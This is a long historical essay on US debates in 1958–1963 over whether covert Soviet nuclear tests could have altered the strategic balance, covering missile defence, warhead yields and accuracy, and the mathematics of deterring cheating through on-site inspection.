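For tests below 3 kilotons, the Chiefs wrote mostly about what scientists could study. They wrote about tests that would lead to specific weapons only when they considered yields up to 10 kilotons. They listed lines of work without estimating how much better the resulting weapons would be, and they mixed routine development with ideas that nobody had shown to be possible. They also had a reason to be generous about what small tests could achieve, because they wanted any treaty to permit tests below the detection threshold, which would have let American laboratories do the same work.

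The Chiefs' list is more consistent with the 1958 working group's view than it first appears. Both groups accepted that small explosions could improve the trigger of a hydrogen bomb. The Chiefs also expected mock-ups to bring major advances in thermonuclear technology, but a mock-up falls short of the test at a quarter of full yield that the working group thought a light warhead would need. The Soviet Union also could not have counted on hiding everything in the table. An ordinary 3-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk would have registered about magnitude 4.8 by the later formula for that site, well above the American detection threshold.

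### The breakthroughs that officials feared

Officials who thought small tests dangerous often had a breakthrough in mind. In March 1961 the Joint Chiefs complained that Fisk's panel gave too little emphasis to the consequences of one, according to a note to the *Memorandum From the President's Adviser on Disarmament (McCloy) to President Kennedy*. The panel did expect that even very small tests would probably reveal something useful that nobody had foreseen. Such discoveries are impossible to assess in advance, but officials named two possibilities: missile defence and pure-fusion weapons.

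Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, warned in *Letter From Secretary of Defense McNamara to the President's Adviser on Disarmament* (1961) that a Soviet breakthrough in missile defence might cripple the American deterrent "with little warning". Tests could show from what distance a nuclear explosion would disable an incoming warhead, and whether explosions at high altitude would blind the defender's own radar. Fisk's panel agreed that the Soviet Union could develop parts of a defensive warhead in concealed underground tests. But better explosives would not solve the critical problems, which were finding the incoming warheads, tracking them and distinguishing them from decoys at a tolerable cost. Studies of using nuclear blasts to sort warheads from decoys were "not encouraging".

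The Panofsky panel made the same criticism of Nike-Zeus, the interceptor the US Army was developing. It argued that an attacker could add missiles and decoys for much less than the defender would have to spend to stop them. Brown replied that the designers of Nike-Zeus had relied on expensive warheads and cautious assumptions about their lethal range, and that better knowledge might lead to a different and much cheaper system. This was a fair point, though Brown was pessimistic about defending cities.

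Later events supported the panels' view. Later in the decade, when the US government considered spending $8–12 billion on a missile defence against China, the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Report Prepared by the Strategic Military Panel* pointed out that the United States had not chosen to build a massive one against the much stronger Soviet Union. A 1972 treaty restricted both countries to token missile defences. The Soviet Union kept a nuclear-armed system around Moscow, but it was far too small to stop a full American attack.

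A pure-fusion weapon would have no fission trigger, so it would need no plutonium or enriched uranium and would produce much less fallout. In 1961 McNamara listed it first among the aims of American testing. A year later Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, told Kennedy that a cheat could develop one through underground tests below the threshold. (The meeting notes have "all-fission bomb", almost certainly a slip.) He added that, given the existing stockpile, such bombs would not at present improve American military capability. Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, doubted their value on a battlefield, because radiation takes time to kill and soldiers could keep fighting in the meantime.

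Bundy had already told the president in *Memorandum from Bundy to President Kennedy, August 8* (1961) that people were talking "much nonsense" about both the neutron bomb and missile defence. He wrote that the scientists seemed to think neither needed tests in the next year or two, while the military argument was based on the opposite assumption.

No country is known to have built a pure-fusion weapon. The US Department of Energy disclosed in 1998 that it had invested substantially in the idea but had not produced a credible design, and the neutron bombs the United States built still used fission. American laboratories tested lawfully underground for nearly three decades after 1963, with far larger explosions than a cheat could have hidden. A small secret Soviet programme would have been very unlikely to do better.

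### Keeping a laboratory ready

According to the *Memorandum of Meeting With President Kennedy*, Leland Haworth, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Kennedy at the end of July 1962 that he thought the Soviet Union could achieve no decisive technical advance by cheating. He worried more that cheating would stimulate work in the violator's laboratories. Scientists will keep working on new ideas if they know they will have a chance to test them, even underground. If their government then suddenly abandons the treaty, they can promptly test those ideas at full scale, and their rivals may have nothing comparable ready.

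The 1958 working group had predicted much the same for any pause in testing. If laboratory staff believed the pause was temporary, they could build up a backlog of untested ideas, but if they believed it was permanent, the weapons groups would "certainly deteriorate rapidly". The moratorium partly supported this prediction. After 1958 the United States dismantled most of its test facilities, and officials later said its designers had concentrated on devices that the military could stockpile without testing.

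The value of cheating therefore depends heavily on how much a country cheats and what it does next. One small test could settle a doubt about an existing design, such as its yield or safety, or show that a new principle worked. It might also produce an unexpected result, but the designers would need further tests to turn that into a weapon. If Fetter is roughly right that a new warhead takes at least half a dozen tests, a single test would seldom be enough to develop one.

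A series of small tests over several years could produce new tactical weapons, better triggers and large savings in fissile material. The Panofsky panel's estimate of three to four years was for this kind of programme. The Soviet Union would still lack high-yield tests of light strategic warheads and most experiments on high-altitude effects. The risk of discovery would also grow with every test, as Bundy reminded Kennedy when he wrote that clandestine testing was "not an absolute matter".

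Open testing after a secret programme could fill those gaps quickly. The Soviet series of autumn 1961 shows roughly how much a prepared laboratory can do in about two months. Bethe and colleagues counted twelve tests between 1.5 and 5 megatons and judged that they should have given Soviet designers "very solid knowledge" of how thermonuclear weapons work. Time's *The Grimmest Meeting* reported that Soviet technology had become almost equal to American technology. But the series included nothing in the lightest class of sub-megaton warheads, where the Soviet Union would need more tests to match the United States. Soviet designers made further progress below a megaton in 1962, but an American committee concluded in February 1963 that this progress had no major military significance, according to the State Department's *List of Documents*.

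The 1961 series also complicates Haworth's argument. Fisk's panel had found that the intelligence did not support claims of Soviet cheating during the moratorium, and the Panofsky panel could not tell either way. Soviet laboratories may well have prepared for the series without any secret explosions, because they expected their government to resume testing. In that case, no seismic network, however sensitive, would have given warning. When Haworth raised the danger of a sudden breakout, Wiesner replied that the United States would have numerous options. The value of those options depended on how quickly the United States could use them, and it had needed until April 1962 to resume atmospheric testing after the Soviet series began.

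## Would those gains have shifted the strategic balance?

Fisk's panel reported in March 1961 on what Soviet designers could learn from secret tests. It had planned a final section on how the new weapons would affect American and Soviet forces, but that section was not ready, and Fisk sent the report without it. In April 1963, with an American treaty proposal already under negotiation in Geneva, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) complained to McNamara that they still knew of no thorough study of the two countries' weapons under a ban. McNamara's staff had written a paper on the subject in July 1962, but they had done it over a weekend.

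A secret test could have changed the strategic balance only if it led to a better warhead that the Soviet Union then produced and deployed in quantity. The new force also had to be able to do something in a war that the old one could not, such as destroy American missiles in their silos or stop them in flight. Finally, leaders in a crisis had to act differently because of this new capability.

Supporters of a ban mostly conceded that secret tests could lead to better warheads, at least for small weapons. They thought deployment would be slow and hard to hide, and they doubted that the improved force could do much that the old one couldn't. Critics tended to assume that better designs would bring a military advantage, or to set aside how a war would go and argue that a technical lead would make Soviet leaders bolder.

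### The case that hidden tests mattered

In July 1961, McNamara wrote a letter recommending that the United States prepare to resume testing. He feared a sudden Soviet breakthrough in missile defence, but also that a combination of ordinary improvements, with no matching American work, might "degrade or possibly even negate" American strategic power. Three years had sometimes been enough for one or two new generations of weapons, and the moratorium had lasted nearly that long. But McNamara did not say how many of the new weapons the Soviet Union would have to build, or what they would do to American forces.

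He also argued that a major Soviet advance would be a political asset "at the conference table" even if it was not decisive. But an advance can't intimidate an opponent who doesn't know about it. To benefit, Soviet leaders would have had to reveal the weapon or deploy it, and the United States could then have begun to respond. A government that knew of its own secret lead might still have taken more risks in a crisis.

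The Joint Chiefs gave a fuller version of the case in a memorandum of April 1963 (JCSM-327-63). They wrote that the Soviet Union could develop most of the components it needed for new tactical weapons, undersea weapons and missile defences in underground tests too small for American instruments to detect. These advances would be "a significant increase in military capability". They thought nuclear war would become less likely if the United States deployed an effective missile defence first, but that the Soviet Union could put much more military pressure on the West if it alone had one. They also pointed out that the United States knew little about Soviet low-yield weapons because it could not detect or analyse the smallest tests.

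This last point was fair, and it made any estimate of the American lead in small weapons less certain. But the Chiefs moved too quickly from components to capability. A warhead is only one component of a missile defence, and in 1963 it was not the one delaying the designers.

CIA director John McCone (1963) started from the weapons each side already had. In *Draft Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence McCone to Secretary of Defense*, he expected a ban to preserve the Soviet lead in very large warheads (13 to 100 megatons). The United States would have three or four times as many long-range missiles, but the Soviet Union was beginning to protect its missiles in hardened sites, which the smaller American warheads would find difficult to destroy. He concluded that the United States would be at a disadvantage in strategic weapons.

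McCone did consider how a testing lead could affect the outcome of a war. But the Soviet lead that worried him came from open tests in the atmosphere, and underground tests of a few kilotons would have added little to it. He also doubted that the Soviet Union would use its largest warheads against American missile sites, since it would have several hundred missiles with warheads of about 10 megatons for that. His point about hardened Soviet sites mattered mainly if the United States meant to attack Soviet missiles before they were launched.

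Senator Thomas Dodd of Connecticut had opposed a comprehensive ban because he thought the Soviet Union could cheat by testing underground. In May 1963 he called for an agreement against all tests that would contaminate the air or the oceans (WSB-TV, 1963). Such an agreement would have left underground tests legal for both countries, so the Soviet Union would have gained nothing by hiding a small one.

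### Why so much depended on missile defence

Realtime1960s' *Highlights of Secretary McNamara's Senate Testimony Today* summarises his August 1963 comparison of the American and Soviet arsenals. The United States had nuclear warheads in "the tens of thousands", including tactical ones. It had more than 500 missiles and would have 1,700 by 1966, while the Soviet Union had only a fraction as many. Hundreds of American bombers were in the air or ready to take off within fifteen minutes, and the Soviet Union could have put fewer than half as many over the United States in a first strike.

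A slightly lighter or cheaper Soviet warhead would have made little difference against an American force of this size. A working missile defence could have made much more, by stopping American missiles from reaching their targets however many there were. Anyone who accepted McNamara's figures and still thought that secret tests could upset the balance therefore had to rest their case largely on missile defence.

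Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, put this argument to a Senate subcommittee in August 1963. Time's *The Atomic Arsenal* quotes him as calling an effective defence "one of the developments which can upset the strategic balance". He thought the Soviet Union was already ahead. But he objected to the Moscow treaty because it would stop the United States from testing in the atmosphere, which is a different concern from small Soviet tests underground.

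McNamara doubted that any missile defence the Soviet Union could deploy soon would be better than Nike-Zeus, which he had rejected as inadequate. He listed six factors that decided how well a defence would work: reaction speed, missile performance, the number of targets it could handle at once, its ability to pick out decoys, its resistance to radar blackout, and its warheads. Time reported that only blackout and warheads required atmospheric tests. A country that cheated only with small underground explosions could have worked on parts of the warhead but would have learned little about blackout.

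In *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban* (1964), Wiesner and Herbert York, who had been the Pentagon's chief scientist, argued that defending against a nuclear attack was close to hopeless. They wrote that the defenders won the Battle of Britain by shooting down about one bomber in ten, because a bomber that survived only ten raids on average could not drop enough high explosive to do crippling damage. But a single hydrogen bomb is enough for each target, so if the attacker has ten missiles for every important target, a defence that stops nine out of ten still fails.

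By this reckoning, a defence that stopped 90 per cent of the 1,700 missiles planned for 1966 would have let 170 through. If a Soviet surprise attack had first destroyed 80 per cent of the missiles, the same defence would have faced 340 and let 34 through. That would still have been a catastrophe for the Soviet Union, but a reckless planner might have seen it as a different kind of war. To destroy that many missiles, though, the Soviet Union would have needed a much larger and more accurate missile force and a way to find American missile submarines at sea, neither of which small secret tests would have provided.

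Wiesner and York also thought that no large weapon system could be fully deployed in secret, because such systems were too big and took too long to deploy. That is the best answer to McNamara's fear in 1961 of losing the American deterrent "with little warning". While the Soviet Union built its radars and interceptors, the United States could have added decoys and put several warheads on each missile. American designers had already developed such devices in response to Nike-Zeus, and these had contributed to its cancellation.

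### Warheads, numbers and accuracy

The same article explains why a better warhead would have added so little to a force of offensive missiles. For a "soft" target such as a city, almost any hydrogen bomb that arrives is enough. The chance of destroying it depends on the reliability of each missile, *r*, and the number sent, *N*:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*.

Two missiles that are each 80 per cent reliable have a 96 per cent chance of destroying a city if both are fired at it, and a larger warhead would not raise that chance.

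For a hardened target such as a missile silo, both yield and accuracy count. The measure of accuracy is the circular error probable, or CEP, which is the radius of the circle around the target within which half the missiles would land. The missile has to land close enough for its blast to break the silo, and the radius of that blast, *R*, grows only as the cube root of the yield. Doubling the yield therefore extends the radius by just 26 per cent. If the missile is perfectly reliable and its shots scatter around the target in a bell curve, the standard formula is

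*P* = 1 − 0.5^((*R*/CEP)²).

For a missile whose blast radius equals its CEP, the formula gives these results:

| Change to the attack | Chance of destroying the silo |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A quarter more yield | 55% |
| Twice the yield | 67% |
| Two of the original missiles | 75% |
| Half the CEP | 94% |

Wiesner and York warned that real missiles do not scatter so neatly, but the comparison illustrates their point. A country could improve its force without a nuclear test by building more missiles or making them more accurate or reliable. Getting more yield from the same weight was the only improvement on their list that required tests, and they thought it offered the least room for further gains.

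Wiesner and York's argument is weaker for weight than for yield. They themselves preferred many small missiles to a few large ones, and lighter warheads make that choice easier. In 1961 McNamara wanted tests partly to develop light warheads for mobile missiles and for missiles that carried several warheads each. From 1970 the United States deployed missiles whose warheads could each strike a different target, and these did change the strategic balance. But they also depended on new guidance systems and years of production. The laboratories developed the warheads with lawful underground tests, many far larger than a country could have hidden.

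A more mobile Soviet deterrent would have both hurt and helped the United States. McNamara thought that smaller high-yield warheads might give the Soviet Union such a deterrent, which would have been harder for the United States to destroy in a first strike. But Soviet leaders who trusted their missiles to survive would also have had less reason to fire them early in a crisis.

The critics had a better argument about production. The United States had much more plutonium and enriched uranium than the Soviet Union, and Haworth thought that designs that used less of this material, or a pure-fusion bomb, might reduce that advantage. The Soviet Union could have made more warheads with the material it saved. Kennedy wondered how much this mattered once both countries had paid for large stockpiles, and nobody at the meeting gave him a figure.

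### McNamara changes his view

On 26 July 1962 Kennedy's senior advisers met to discuss a new treaty proposal. According to *Memorandum for the Record Prepared by McCone, July 26*, McNamara asked how far the Soviet Union could improve its weapons with tests below the detection threshold, which he put at about 14 kilotons. William Foster, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, doubted that Soviet leaders would risk getting caught, and Wiesner supported him. McNamara replied that the United States had to weigh the danger even if the Soviets cheated at only half the threshold, or 7 kilotons.

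He then warned of a second danger, that without a treaty testing would continue and more countries would probably acquire nuclear weapons. He named West Germany, Italy, Israel, Japan and India. A year earlier, in 1961, he had written that a resumption of American tests would probably not affect the spread of weapons much. Now he wanted officials to compare the risk of Soviet cheating with the risk of having no treaty, and those at the meeting agreed to do so.

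The result was the weekend paper, *The US-USSR Military Balance With and Without a Test Ban*. Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, summarised it for Kennedy on 30 July in a meeting that the president recorded, and Naftali later published the transcript. Nitze said the Soviet Union was level or ahead in the largest weapons, but the United States had a clear lead at lower yields because its warheads were smaller and more efficient and its missile technology was generally better. If both countries kept testing, the Soviet Union would gradually learn what the Americans already knew, and the two would become more equal.

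That was a real change from the 1961 letter. McNamara had then expected the United States to do at least as well as the Soviet Union if both tested openly, and thought the advances would probably matter more to the American side. Nitze's summary implied that open competition would erode the American lead. The Soviet tests of autumn 1961 had probably helped change minds at the Pentagon, because they had shown how quickly Soviet designers could catch up when unrestrained.

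Kennedy then asked whether the pure-fusion bomb was valuable enough to justify giving up a test ban when both countries already had so many weapons. McNamara said he had not been able to put on paper "a clear analysis" of why sole possession of it would give one side a substantial military advantage if the other had a large stockpile. A year earlier, he had put this weapon first among the aims of American testing. Wiesner added that even if the Soviet Union developed it by cheating, it was hard to see how it could upset the military balance. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, believed there was an advantage in having the bomb but did not explain what it was.

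Wiesner also thought that if the Soviet Union suddenly abandoned the treaty, the United States could recover from a Soviet head start of a year or two, for example by building more missiles. His claim was about the overall strategic balance and did not depend on the United States matching every Soviet advance in warheads.

According to Naftali, Kennedy believed by 1 August that McNamara considered six inspections a year enough, about half the lowest figure the United States was then demanding. McNamara had insisted only days earlier on taking cheating into account, so he had not dismissed it as harmless. But he no longer treated Soviet progress in weapon design as in itself a loss of American security. In August 1963 he told the Senate that American nuclear forces were "manifestly superior" and that the treaty signed in Moscow would help keep them so.

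### The choice of comparison

Rusk made the administration's public case in March 1963, when he listed three requirements for an effective treaty (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament*, 1963). Verification had to deter the Soviet Union from cheating, any undetected violation had to be too limited to affect the military balance substantially, and the United States had to stay ready to test in case the Soviet Union abandoned the agreement. Rusk said Kennedy and his chief security advisers had concluded that undetected tests would not significantly alter the balance.

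The second requirement isolates the harm done by cheating by comparing a treaty that the Soviet Union violates with one that both countries obey. But a government deciding whether to sign also has to consider what would happen without a treaty, when the Soviet Union could test openly at any yield. Rusk said he was aware of the risks of an undetected violation, but he thought a future with no limits on nuclear weapons was more dangerous. He suggested that the United States might have been safer in 1963 if it had reached an agreement several years earlier.

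An example with invented numbers shows how much this choice matters. Suppose the American lead is 10 points and would stay at 10 under a ban that both sides obey. It would fall to 8 if the Soviet Union cheated, and to 6 if there were no treaty and both sides tested freely. Cheating would then reduce the lead by 2 points, but the United States would still be 2 points better off than without a treaty. If testing freely would instead raise the American lead to 11, the same amount of Soviet cheating would be a good reason to reject the treaty.

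Much of the disagreement was about that last number. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs believed that the United States could achieve or maintain superiority in every area of nuclear weapons technology only through an energetic testing programme, in the air as well as underground. They considered what the United States would lose if it stopped testing and what the Soviet Union could still gain in secret, but said much less about what Soviet designers would gain from an equally energetic programme. Rusk thought neither side was likely to turn further tests into a major advantage that the other could not match or offset, because "nature does not yield up its secrets with political favoritism".

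The record of 1961 and 1962 favours Rusk and Nitze here. J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, argued during the Senate debate, in *Mr. Fulbright. The On-Site Inspections*, that those two years of tests had led Soviet scientists to believe they had reached rough technical parity in many critical areas. He admitted that he was guessing at what they felt. But American officials also believed that the Soviet Union had caught up a good deal, and it had done so with open tests.

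McNamara's 1961 letter dealt with a harder situation. The United States was observing a moratorium with no inspectors, while the Soviet Union might have been testing as much as it liked underground and in space. It was easy to prefer open testing by both sides to that. McNamara acknowledged that the case for resuming American tests would be weaker if the United States could be sure that the Soviet Union had stopped. A treaty with inspections would have limited the tests that a cheating country dared to hold, though it would not have provided certainty.

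These comparisons do not determine how much weight to give the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. An analyst could accept that hidden Soviet tests would put the United States at some disadvantage and still favour a ban because it might keep a fifth or sixth country from building a bomb. McCone recorded that all the advisers at the July 1962 meeting were very worried about such spread and considered it as serious a danger as Soviet cheating.

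### The Joint Chiefs and the Moscow treaty

In July 1963, as negotiators prepared to meet in Moscow, the Chiefs had to assess the limited treaty. It would leave underground tests legal, so the Soviet Union would no longer have to hide small ones. The Chiefs now worried about secret tests in the air, in space and under water.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963) sets out six criteria. American military strength relative to the Soviet Union must not suffer significantly from giving up American tests everywhere except underground, or from secret Soviet tests. The United States must continue underground tests fast enough to maintain progress and stay ready to resume tests in the atmosphere. It must also be willing to withdraw from the treaty on reasonable evidence of a violation, and withdrawal must be simple.

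The Chiefs doubted that the treaty met either of the first two conditions. They thought the Soviet Union could, without being caught, set off occasional explosions of up to 20 kilotons high above remote parts of the southern hemisphere, kiloton explosions under water, and an occasional very large one in outer space. These tests could bring it progress that the United States could not match in missile defence, anti-submarine weapons and very large bombs. The Chiefs called the treaty "militarily disadvantageous", though they found it hard to say by how much, and wrote that only overriding non-military reasons could justify it. They still thought it less risky than a comprehensive ban.

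Less than four weeks later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported ratification. Their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12* reduced the six criteria to four and made the wording more lenient. Successful cheating must not have a "seriously" adverse effect on the military balance; the July wording was "significantly". The Soviet Union must not have or be able to gain a significant lead in an important area that the United States could not overcome under the treaty. Withdrawal still had to be simple. If the treaty did not fully meet the conditions on Soviet leads and cheating, advantages elsewhere could make up for it.

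The Chiefs also distinguished, as their July memorandum had not, between technological superiority, meaning better weapon designs, and net superiority, which also depends on the number of weapons, the means of delivering them and the capacity to produce more. The Soviet Union led in the technology of very large weapons and perhaps in missile defence, but the United States was clearly ahead in its ability to fight a strategic nuclear war and probably ahead in tactical nuclear war. Given this balance, the Chiefs judged that whatever the Soviet Union learned by cheating would be "a relatively minor factor", provided that the United States adopted adequate safeguards.

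They asked for four safeguards:

- an aggressive programme of underground tests
- modern laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
- facilities for promptly resuming tests in the atmosphere
- better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work

These measures were meant to keep a Soviet technical gain from becoming a lasting advantage, and to let the United States respond quickly if the Soviet Union abandoned the treaty. They would not have prevented secret tests.

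The Chiefs thought the treaty had military disadvantages. They accepted that it would leave the Soviet Union ahead in very large weapons, but said they had never considered the largest ones important. They expected political gains to make up for the other disadvantages. The treaty might deepen the split between the Soviet Union and China, slow the spread of nuclear weapons and reduce tension. Their most serious reservation was that the public would relax and the United States and its allies would spend less on defence.

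Political considerations outside the memorandum probably helped as well. By August the government had signed the treaty, and rejecting it would have had drawbacks of its own. General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief, told senators he would probably have advised against the treaty if it had still been only a proposal, according to the newspaper report *S.A.C. Head Against Test-Ban Treaty*. The other three Chiefs said they had not considered that question but would probably have supported the treaty anyway.

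The Chiefs' August judgment doesn't carry over directly to a comprehensive ban. Under the Moscow treaty American designers could go on testing underground, and the Chiefs relied on that to limit the value of Soviet cheating. A comprehensive ban would have stopped American testing while a cheat carried on with small tests. In July the Chiefs had repeated that such a ban, without adequate inspection and without permission to test below the detection threshold, would endanger national security, and they did not withdraw that objection in August. But their point about net superiority did not depend on which tests were legal. If the Soviet Union had secretly tested a few kilotons underground, the United States would still have had the thousands of weapons that made secret atmospheric tests a minor matter.

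## How likely did a cheat have to be caught?

Rusk's first requirement for a treaty was that verification should deter the Soviet Union from cheating. Deterring a cheat is easier than catching one every time, but American officials did not always separate the two. When Kennedy called cheating quite risky for the Soviet Union in August 1962, he was thinking of deterrence. But at the same meeting John McCloy, his former disarmament adviser, said, "I've got to know whether they are cheating," according to Naftali's transcript, and he wanted inspectors to visit any suspicious event to find out.

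No available system could have given McCloy that certainty. Kennedy's standard was easier to meet, because a network could miss most individual tests and still deter cheating, as long as a useful programme needed several tests and the Soviet Union would lose more from discovery than it would gain from the tests.

### When cheating doesn't pay

Suppose a government is deciding whether to start a secret test programme. Three quantities matter:

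- *G* is what it gains, compared with keeping the treaty, if nobody finds out
- *L* is what it loses, compared with keeping the treaty, if somebody does
- *P* is the chance that somebody finds out at some point in the programme

On average the programme gains (1 − *P*) × *G* and loses *P* × *L*. A government that goes by averages will therefore keep the treaty if

*P* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If a cheat would lose as much from discovery as it would gain from success, the chance of discovery has to be above 50 per cent to deter it. If the loss is four times the gain, the chance has to be above 20 per cent, and if the loss is a quarter of the gain, it has to be above 80 per cent. Gilpatric made the same point when he told the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee that a three-in-four chance of getting caught might or might not deter, depending on the cheat's incentives and on what would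 follow discovery. By the formula, that chance deters if the loss is more than a third of the gain.

All three quantities are the cheat's own estimates. Nobody in Washington knew how Soviet leaders valued a better battlefield warhead or a broken treaty, so officials could not use the formula to work out how many inspections to ask for. The formula does show why officials who agreed about the seismology could still disagree about the treaty.

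*P* refers to the whole programme. If each test carries a chance *p* of discovery, and the tests are independent of one another, then over *n* tests

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A Soviet planner who tested at Gilpatric's evasion threshold would have a three-in-four chance of escaping identification each time. If a new warhead took six tests, the chance of escaping identification on all six would be only 18 per cent. The planner would have to get the risk on each test below 5 per cent to have a three-in-four chance of completing the series without being identified. That would require much smaller explosions, from which the designers would learn less.

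Two things weaken this argument. A cheat caught at the fifth test still has the results of the first four, so the loss from late discovery is smaller than the loss from early discovery. And innocent governments can come under suspicion too. Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, a paper from the Livermore weapons laboratory, added false accusations to the calculation. They let *x* be the chance that the inspecting side responds if the other side cheats, and *y* the chance that it does not respond if the other side complies. The inspected government complies as long as

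*y* V3 + (1 − *y*) V1 > *x* V2 + (1 − *x*) V4,

where V4 is the value it puts on cheating undetected, V3 on complying in peace, V2 on cheating and being challenged, and V1 on complying and being accused anyway. When *y* is 1 this reduces to the simpler condition, with *G* equal to V4 − V3 and *L* equal to V3 − V2.

Suppose the four values are 1, 0.7, 0.2 and 0. If there are no false accusations, a 38 per cent chance of catching a cheat is enough to deter. If an innocent government has a one-in-five chance of being accused, the figure rises to 55 per cent, because compliance is less attractive. False accusations were a real risk, since there were dozens of unexplained earthquakes a year on Soviet territory. The United States could have caught every detectable test by treating each unexplained event as a violation, but the Soviet Union would then have had nothing to gain by complying. Lippitz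 and Strait point out that a government can miss fewer violations by demanding less evidence, or make fewer false accusations by demanding more, but can reduce both errors only by improving the verification system. On-site inspection was one way to improve it, since a visit might show whether an event was an earthquake or a nuclear test.

### Seven inspections and eighty events

In February 1963 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought the number of inspections then under discussion would be a substantial deterrent. It expected "a good probability of detecting at least one of a series of tests" scattered among natural events. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that they had never approved fewer than 12 to 20 inspections a year, a number based on inspecting 20 per cent of suspicious events. They understood that the agency was ready to accept five or six. The Air Force centre that ran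 the detection network said inspectors would have had little chance of choosing even one of a series of hidden tests.

The Chiefs' own numbers are not quite consistent. They insisted that all 150 unidentified events were suspicious, but inspecting 20 per cent of those would take 30 inspections. At that rate, a quota of 12 to 20 corresponds to 60 to 100 suspicious events, a range that includes the 75 that showed no sign of natural origin.

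Suppose, then, that the Soviet Union hides 5 tests in a year among those 75 natural events, and that inspectors choose 7 of the 80 at random. They leave 73 events unvisited. The first test has a 73 in 80 chance of being one of these, the second then has a 72 in 79 chance, and so on:

(73/80) × (72/79) × (71/78) × (70/77) × (69/76) ≈ 0.62.

The chance that inspectors visit at least one test is therefore about 38 per cent. If half of the visits to real test sites produce proof, the chance of proving at least one violation is about 20 per cent. Other assumptions, still with 5 hidden tests, give these results:

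| Natural events on the list | Inspections | Chance of visiting a test | Chance of proving one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 7 | 21% | 11% |
| 75 | 7 | 38% | 20% |
| 75 | 15 | 66% | 39% |
| 75 | 20 | 77% | 49% |
| 25 | 7 | 76% | 47% |

The assumption that half the visits succeed may be too optimistic. The Chiefs reported that even with well-placed stations, an event had only a two-thirds chance of lying within the 700 square kilometres around its estimated position. The agency proposed to let inspectors search 300 square kilometres, or 500 where the seismic data were poorer. If the location errors follow a bell curve, the 300 square kilometres would contain the explosion a little less than 40 per cent of the time. This supports the Chiefs' complaint that more than half of the visits to real test sites would fail because of the limit. A team in the right area would still have to find evidence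 of a test, and the Chiefs wanted teams to be able to stay for up to six months.

For a single year of testing, then, the Chiefs had the stronger argument. A 20 per cent chance of proof is low, and it deters only a government that expects to lose, if caught, more than four times what it hopes to gain. But the serious Soviet gains that the Panofsky panel feared would have taken three to four years of extensive testing. If a cheat hides five tests every year and each year's inspections are independent, the chance of proof reaches 49 per cent after three years and 60 per cent after four. The agency's claim is stronger for such a programme than for a single test, for which the chance of proof would have been less than 5 per cent.

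### What intelligence adds

If analysts can rule out 50 of the 75 natural events before choosing where to go, seven inspections do about as well as 20 random ones, as the last row of the table shows. The agency was counting on screening of this kind.

The Chiefs' warning about the Arctic applies here, though. If all five tests were among the events that analysts had dismissed, seven inspections of the short list would find nothing. The United States could have kept some visits for unlikely places. With five inspections on the short list and two on the rest, a cheat would run a 63 per cent risk of a visit by testing in the likely places but only 18 per cent by testing elsewhere, so it would test elsewhere. If the visits were divided to make both choices about equally risky, the chance of a visit would be a little over a third, no better than if inspections were drawn at random.

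So narrowing the list helps only if the cheat can't easily move its tests in response. Deep water meets that condition better than remoteness does. A satellite photograph of fresh digging is better still, if the cheat did not know about the satellite. The Chiefs also noticed that the agency's proposal undercut its own argument. The proposal would have required the United States to locate an event from seismic data submitted to an international commission, and would not have allowed it to use secret intelligence to choose the precise area to search.

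### Failures that come together

Under the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, *P* rises reassuringly fast with the number of tests, but the formula holds only if the chance of detecting each test is independent of the others. Tests in one programme have a lot in common. The same engineers prepare them, often in the same rock, and hide them by the same method from the same instruments.

The planner's six tests each have a one-in-four chance of discovery, so if the tests are independent, the chance of discovery over the whole series is 82 per cent. But the one-in-four figure could instead reflect American uncertainty about the method of concealment, with an even chance that it works perfectly and an even chance that it works badly, giving each test a one-in-two chance of discovery. The average risk per test would still be one in four, but the chance of discovery over six tests would be only 49 per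 cent. It would never pass 50 per cent however many tests followed, and if the method either always worked or always failed, six tests would carry the same risk as one.

A cheat might also begin with one small test and continue only if no one reacted. The lack of a reaction would be some encouragement, though the other side might still be quietly collecting evidence.

Common causes can also work against the cheat. Several unexplained tremors from one place with no history of earthquakes would attract attention even if each was unremarkable. The discovery of one test would also lead analysts to recheck old records. Nobody could calculate the net effect, which is a reason to distrust any precise figure for *P*, high or low.

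### Dresher's game

The calculations so far assume that inspectors can wait until the end of the year and then choose which events to visit. In practice they would have had to decide sooner. *On-site inspection*, from the CTBTO, the organisation that prepares to enforce the later comprehensive ban, explains that aftershocks become rarer every day and that some of the most telling radioactive traces soon decay. Under that treaty, inspectors must reach the border within six days of a request. A government with seven visits a year therefore has to decide on each event without knowing what will come later, while the other side can count how many visits remain.

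Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at RAND, analyzed this as a game. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher 1962) named seismic events under a test ban as one application. The smallest interesting case has two periods and one inspection. The cheat may test once or not at all, and scores +1 for a test that nobody inspects, −1 for a test that inspectors catch, and 0 for complying. An inspection in the same period as a test always catches it.

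Look at the first period. If the inspector uses the inspection and the cheat has waited, the cheat can test safely in the second period and score 1. If the inspector saves the inspection and the cheat has waited, the cheat knows that a second-period test would fail, so it complies and scores 0. The cheat's scores are:

| | Cheat tests now | Cheat waits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits now | −1 | +1 |
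| Inspector saves the visit | +1 | 0 |

If either player were predictable, the other could exploit it. If the inspector visits in the first period with probability *p*, a cheat who tests in that period expects a payoff of (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*, and a cheat who waits expects *p*. The inspector does best by making these equal, which gives *p* = 1/3. The cheat then expects 1/3 either way, compared with 1 if there were no inspection. By the same reasoning, the cheat should test in the first period one time in three.

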